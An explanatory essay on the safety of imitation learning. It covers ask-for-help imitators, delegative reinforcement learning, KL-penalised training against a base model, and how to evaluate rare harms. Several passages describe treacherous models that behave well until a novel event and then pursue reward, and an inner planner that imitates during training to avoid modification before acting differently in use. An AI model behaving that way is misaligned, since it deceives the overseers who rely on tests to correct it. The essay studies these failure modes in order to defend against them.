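Some alignment researchers would rather have AI systems copy people than pursue what people seem to want, because people's goals are hard to infer from their behaviour. They argue that a good imitator is safer because it will almost never do what people almost never do, so nobody has to list everything it should avoid. But the usual measures of how well a learner imitates are a poor test of this claim, because they are averages, which rare actions barely affect.

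### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a system administrator handles routine requests, making a backup first one time in a hundred and wiping the server by mistake one time in a million. A record of 100 requests may well contain neither action. In that case, an imitator that adds one to every count would wipe the server nearly 10,000 times as often as the administrator does, while an imitator that gives unseen actions a probability of zero would never make a backup.

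An imitator trained on far more data can behave much like the administrator on average and still be dangerous. In the table, extra log loss measures how much worse each imitator predicts the administrator's next action than a perfect copy would.

| Imitator | Backs up first | Wipes the server | Total variation distance | Extra log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect copy | 1% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
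| Backs up too often | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.0031 |
| Hardly ever backs up | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Wipes too often | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

The imitator that wipes too often scores best of the three flawed imitators on both measures. In a million requests, it would wipe the server about 1,000 times, compared with once for the administrator. Log loss heavily penalises an imitator for neglecting something the administrator does, but hardly at all for occasionally doing something the administrator almost never does.

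Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that we should be much less concerned when an event's probability rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from one in a billion to 1%. Both are increases of about one percentage point, but the second multiplies the probability by ten million. People go to great lengths to keep the worst events rare, so an event's extreme rarity may be a sign that it would be terrible.

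The risk of an irreversible error also accumulates over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore scores a learner by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step safely has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

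Most formal guarantees for imitation assume that the environment restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda drop this assumption. Their imitator has one continuous life, starts with no data, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each is a complete policy with a prior weight.
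2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
3. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
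5. Take each action with that lowest probability. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a driver at an obstacle:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If model A is correct, the driver chooses to go right in 30% of the cases where the imitator asks. The car then goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the driver's own rate.

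As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. If it asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the answers add at most θ times the demonstrator's own rate, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times that rate, and never more than double. A wipe that the administrator would cause once in a million requests stays below two in a million, even in a situation nobody has recorded.

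An imitator that averages its models can be far more likely than the demonstrator to take a harmful action. If an administrator would wipe the server with probability 0.0001%, but a false model with 10% of the weight puts that probability at 1%, the average is at least 0.1%, or 1,000 times the administrator's rate. If the imitator instead uses the lowest probability among the models it has kept, the false model's 1% has no effect when any other kept model gives a lower figure.

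### What the guarantee covers

The limit depends on the imitator keeping the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is one in 1,000, setting α to one in 100,000 makes this probability at least 99%.

They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

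$$\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

A finite sum still permits infinitely many questions. For example, an imitator that asks with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step t satisfies such a limit, but it would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in its first million.

The bound is enormous. With three actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask for help at every step of any feasible run without exceeding it. The method did much better in a toy example than the bound guarantees. In the example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four features at random with different probabilities for each client. A client quits if there is strong evidence that the probabilities are wrong, or as soon as a feature they insist on is missing. The imitator began with about half a million models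 of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the models it still considered plausible gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11.

Disasters can also result from many steps that each look harmless. The factor of 1 + θ applies at every step, so with θ = 0.2, the probability of a particular ten-step sequence could grow by a factor of up to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event over a whole run remains unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, but their bound is extremely weak. Even in the easiest case, with two equally likely models, two actions, a single step and α = 0.005, the bound is above 1, and so useless, unless the event's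 probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸. The one-step argument is far more informative here, since it shows that asking at most doubles the risk. Cohen and colleagues say that better bounds may well exist.

The guarantee also does little for rare precautions. Suppose the imitator has kept two models of the administrator, one that makes a backup 1% of the time and one that never does. The lower of the two backup probabilities is zero, so the imitator never makes a backup by itself, and it asks the administrator only 1% of the time. The administrator answers "back up first" in 1% of those cases, so a backup happens about once in 10,000 requests. The imitator can't discard the false model until that happens, by which point the administrator acting alone would have made about 100 backups.

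A precaution that people reliably take in response to a visible danger is safer. If the administrator always makes a backup when the disk is failing, going ahead without one is something the administrator never does, so the limit of 1 + θ applies to it.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The most demanding assumption is realizability, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. The designer must also guess the true model's prior weight to set α. For events over whole runs, the world must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. This assumption may fail if customers treat an AI system differently from a human employee.

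One concern in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post announcing the result, was how many questions the imitator would have to ask. If there are 1,000 equally weighted models and each of the 999 false ones is wrong about a different decision, then each decision has one dissenting model, and the imitator must ask about all 999 to be safe. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. That number could be enormous for a realistic model of a person.

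The post's author replied that most false models would disagree with the person early on, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. This seems right for models that are merely inaccurate, but the critic was worried about models that predict perfectly until a moment when an error would do great harm. If the true model takes a trillion bits to describe and a treacherous one takes 100 bits fewer, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models with at least as much prior weight as the true one.

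One commenter suggested that the imitator ask the demonstrator only when treacherous models could change the outcome. Suppose these models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. If the demonstrator is deterministic and chooses between two actions, the imitator can act without asking when one action leads by more than ε, or when every remaining model agrees. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 100, ignoring constants. But nobody knows how large ε/δ is in practice, and a critic thought it could well exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

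Two other objections concern implementation. First, the exact method needs far too much computation to run. An obvious substitute is to train several neural networks and ask for help whenever they disagree, but networks trained in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes, so they may all be confident in the same wrong answer. The post's author accepted this and claimed a solution only for idealised reasoning. Second, asking for help is safe only if somebody answers in time. If many systems meet the same unfamiliar event at once, they may all stop and wait for help that isn't available.

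### Advisers who avoid traps

Asking for help can also let a learner outperform its adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward the learner can get. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a trap. A learner that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely by itself, because it would have to press one.

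Kosoy's agent can delegate any decision to an adviser. The adviser never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent works roughly like this:

1. Keep a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and discard those that become too unlikely.
2. Pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and plan the best course of action under it for a while.
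3. Before each action, check that the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. Otherwise, delegate.

This method depends on the adviser's support, meaning the set of actions the adviser might take. How often the adviser takes each action matters only because the best action has to appear often enough for the agent to learn about it. Variation helps because an adviser who tries different safe actions shows the agent what each one does. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bounds imply about ten times as many delegations and about a tenth of the average shortfall. The result holds only for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

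In the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussion, Cohen asked what would happen if the adviser had a one-in-a-billion chance of falling into a trap. Kosoy confirmed that the theorem then puts no limit on how often the agent falls into it, because the agent treats anything the adviser might do as safe and so could take the one-in-a-billion action every time. But Kosoy also said that the theorem extends to advisers whose unsafe actions are much less likely than their best ones.

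Cohen wanted to limit the ratio of the agent's unsafe actions to the adviser's without having to know the adviser's error rate beforehand. Kosoy explained that the two approaches have different goals, since Cohen's imitator only has to match the demonstrator, while Kosoy's agent has to do better, which requires stronger assumptions.

Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows an adviser who sometimes makes fatal mistakes, and doesn't require the agent to know the reward. In its simplest example, one of three actions is a trap, another earns nothing and the third earns 1. The adviser chooses the last two almost equally often, and so earns about half of the possible reward. The agent delegates for a while, sees which action the adviser takes most often, and then always takes that one.

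The adviser might fall into the trap during this time. If the agent plans about t steps ahead, it delegates on the order of $t^{2/3}$ times, which is 10,000 for a million steps. An adviser with a one-in-10,000 chance of falling into the trap each time would have a 63% chance of falling into it at least once. The theorem therefore requires the adviser to become more careful as the agent plans further ahead. In the three-action example, the trap's probability must shrink faster than $e^{-t^{2/3}}$. No human adviser could meet that standard over long periods.

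Real situations also rarely repeat exactly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between them. Even so, they prove that in the worst case a learner must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes aren't fatal, the rate of asking and the learner's extra risk of catastrophe can both fall towards zero.

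*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. Its bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To reduce the bound on the average shortfall per step tenfold, T must grow by a factor of $10^{2n+2}$, which is 10,000 for one dimension and $10^{22}$ for ten. Both results also assume a deterministic mentor. If the mentor's behaviour varied, one answer would show only one of several things the mentor might do in similar situations.

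### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers often start with an imitator and then train it to earn reward. To stop it from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise its KL divergence from the original imitator, called the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, described this as standard practice for leading language models at the time.

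The penalty uses reverse KL, so if the base model were a perfect copy of a person, the agent could never do anything the person would never do. But a learned base model gives at least a small probability to many such actions. If the base model gives an action probability q, an agent that takes it with certainty incurs a penalty of ln(1/q). The penalty for always wiping the server is 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) when measured against the administrator, but 6.9 nats when measured against the imitator in the last row of the first table. It would be infinite when measured against a person who would never wipe the server.

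Training the base model to predict people well doesn't ensure that the agent avoids actions a person would never take. Log loss keeps the divergence from the person to the base model small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the base model small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the person. If the person never wipes the server and the base model does so 0.5% of the time, the divergence from the person to the base model is only 0.005. An agent that exactly copies the base model incurs no penalty, though its divergence from the person is infinite.

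The problem is worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter descriptions more prior weight:

1. Take any policy that fits the record. Now consider another that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. Until that event, the record can't distinguish the two, so the imitator can't rule out the second.
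3. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second policy keeps about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the weight of the first.
4. After the event, the agent can follow the second policy for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long the run lasts and however safely people behaved in the data.

More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite huge datasets.

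Limiting total variation distance is even less safe. Even if the base model were perfect, a limit of 0.01 would let the agent wipe the server 1% of the time, 10,000 times the administrator's rate.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either, so the conversation filled up with short, neutral turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the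 base model better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, but they had no sample of such conversations to check. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, possibly including blank dialogue templates, so the silences may accurately reflect its training data. The experiment did not test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. But it does show that a modest total penalty can let an agent switch to a pattern of behaviour that the base model would rarely start by itself.

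One proposed remedy is to use the ask-for-help imitator as the base model. As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the person among its candidates, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for departing from the person would be, and an action the person would never take stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues call this rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do." The agent will sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to build a practical version that keeps the guarantee.

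### The case that plain imitation is safe

A plain imitator only samples from its predictions, so if it gives a catastrophic action a probability of one in a billion, it takes that action about once in a billion tries. An agent trained for reward may instead search for weaknesses in its base model. This is why Cohen and Hutter can consider imitation comparatively safe while warning about systems that plan for long-term reward.

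Nobody has ever had the power to take total control of humanity, so history doesn't show that people would refuse it. This leaves a gap in the basic argument that an imitator which took control would be a very poor imitation. The other point, that very few people would accept human extinction whatever power they had, is stronger.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator might become dangerous anyway. In one of these, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data, and people don't pursue their goals by taking over the world. A system capable of taking over the world should be able to distinguish the two ideas.

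Another argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a network containing a planner with its own goals. The planner would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then act differently once in use. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, an imitator's training gives such a planner no reason to believe that its choices affect a lasting outside world. Second, the planner's only useful contribution during training would be to approve the output of the part that predicts people, so training should replace it with something that always approves.

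They admit that the second reply depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive. Ordinary accuracy tests can't settle the matter either, because this planner is assumed to imitate perfectly whenever it is tested, which makes this another case of two policies producing the same record.

### Three objections to relying on imitation

A system that only copies people may perform worse than other systems, which would give developers a strong incentive to abandon it. The chess experiments showed that imitators can outperform their demonstrators by averaging out errors, but this doesn't give them skills that nobody has. One alternative is to combine many imitators into a larger system, then train a new imitator to copy that system. In the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussion, the post's author expected the error bounds to carry over from each round of this process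 to the next, but to grow. Thousands of copies of the same people may also be unsafe when they work together.

**Unfamiliar situations.** Human records give little guidance for situations in which an imitator may have to act faster than any person, with access that no person has had, or alongside many copies of itself. Copies can also fail together. If 1,000 administrators each have an independent 1% chance today of making a mistake that takes down their server, about ten servers will fail. If 1,000 identical imitators all make that mistake on the same 1% of days, the average failure rate is the same, but every server fails on those days.

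The third problem is that an imitator can turn differences between people into variation in its own behaviour. Suppose one administrator in 1,000 would steal data at every opportunity and the rest never would. An employer who hires one at random has a 0.1% chance of hiring the thief. An imitator trained on all of them, and sampling afresh for each request, steals on average once in 1,000 requests. After 1,000 requests, there is a 63% chance that it has stolen something. An imitator that adopts one person's character for a whole run would avoid this, but a user might be able to prompt it into adopting the thief's.

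Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. They argue that no human author could write a takeover plan that works. This argument is reassuring about extinction but not about crimes such as fraud, which people already know how to commit.

### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator should list specific harms and measure how often the imitator causes each one in situations where it could. The evaluator should construct these situations directly, because testing on typical requests is inefficient. Suppose an imitator has an opportunity to do serious harm in one request out of 1,000. Three million random tests without an incident would show with 95% confidence that its overall rate of harm is below one in a million. But only about 3,000 of those tests would have included an opportunity, so they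 would show only that the imitator does harm in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations.

A developer can calculate the probability that a language model will give a particular harmful response without waiting for it to appear. However, the same harm can usually occur through many different wordings or sequences of actions, and their probabilities add up.

An evaluator should test precautions separately, by comparing how often the imitator checks, refuses or stops in a given situation with how often careful people do. The comparison should use the ratio of the two rates, and the imitator and the people should have the same information. An imitator that makes a backup 0.01% of the time when people do so 1% of the time differs from them by less than one percentage point, but it omits 99% of the backups they would make.

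If developers have trained the imitator further for reward, earlier results no longer apply and the evaluator has to repeat the tests. The evaluator should also ask for the total divergence from the base model over a whole task. Cohen and colleagues recommend this over the average per token because a single early switch can change everything that follows. In their experiment, silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, even though the average divergence was lower.

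If a system asks for help, the evaluator needs to know how often it asks, who answers, how quickly, and what the system does while it waits. If it asks when several models disagree, someone should test it on situations unlike its training data and count how often all the models are confidently wrong at the same time. The evaluator should also know who gave the demonstrations, whether the developer pooled them, and whether the imitator can switch from one person's behaviour to another's.
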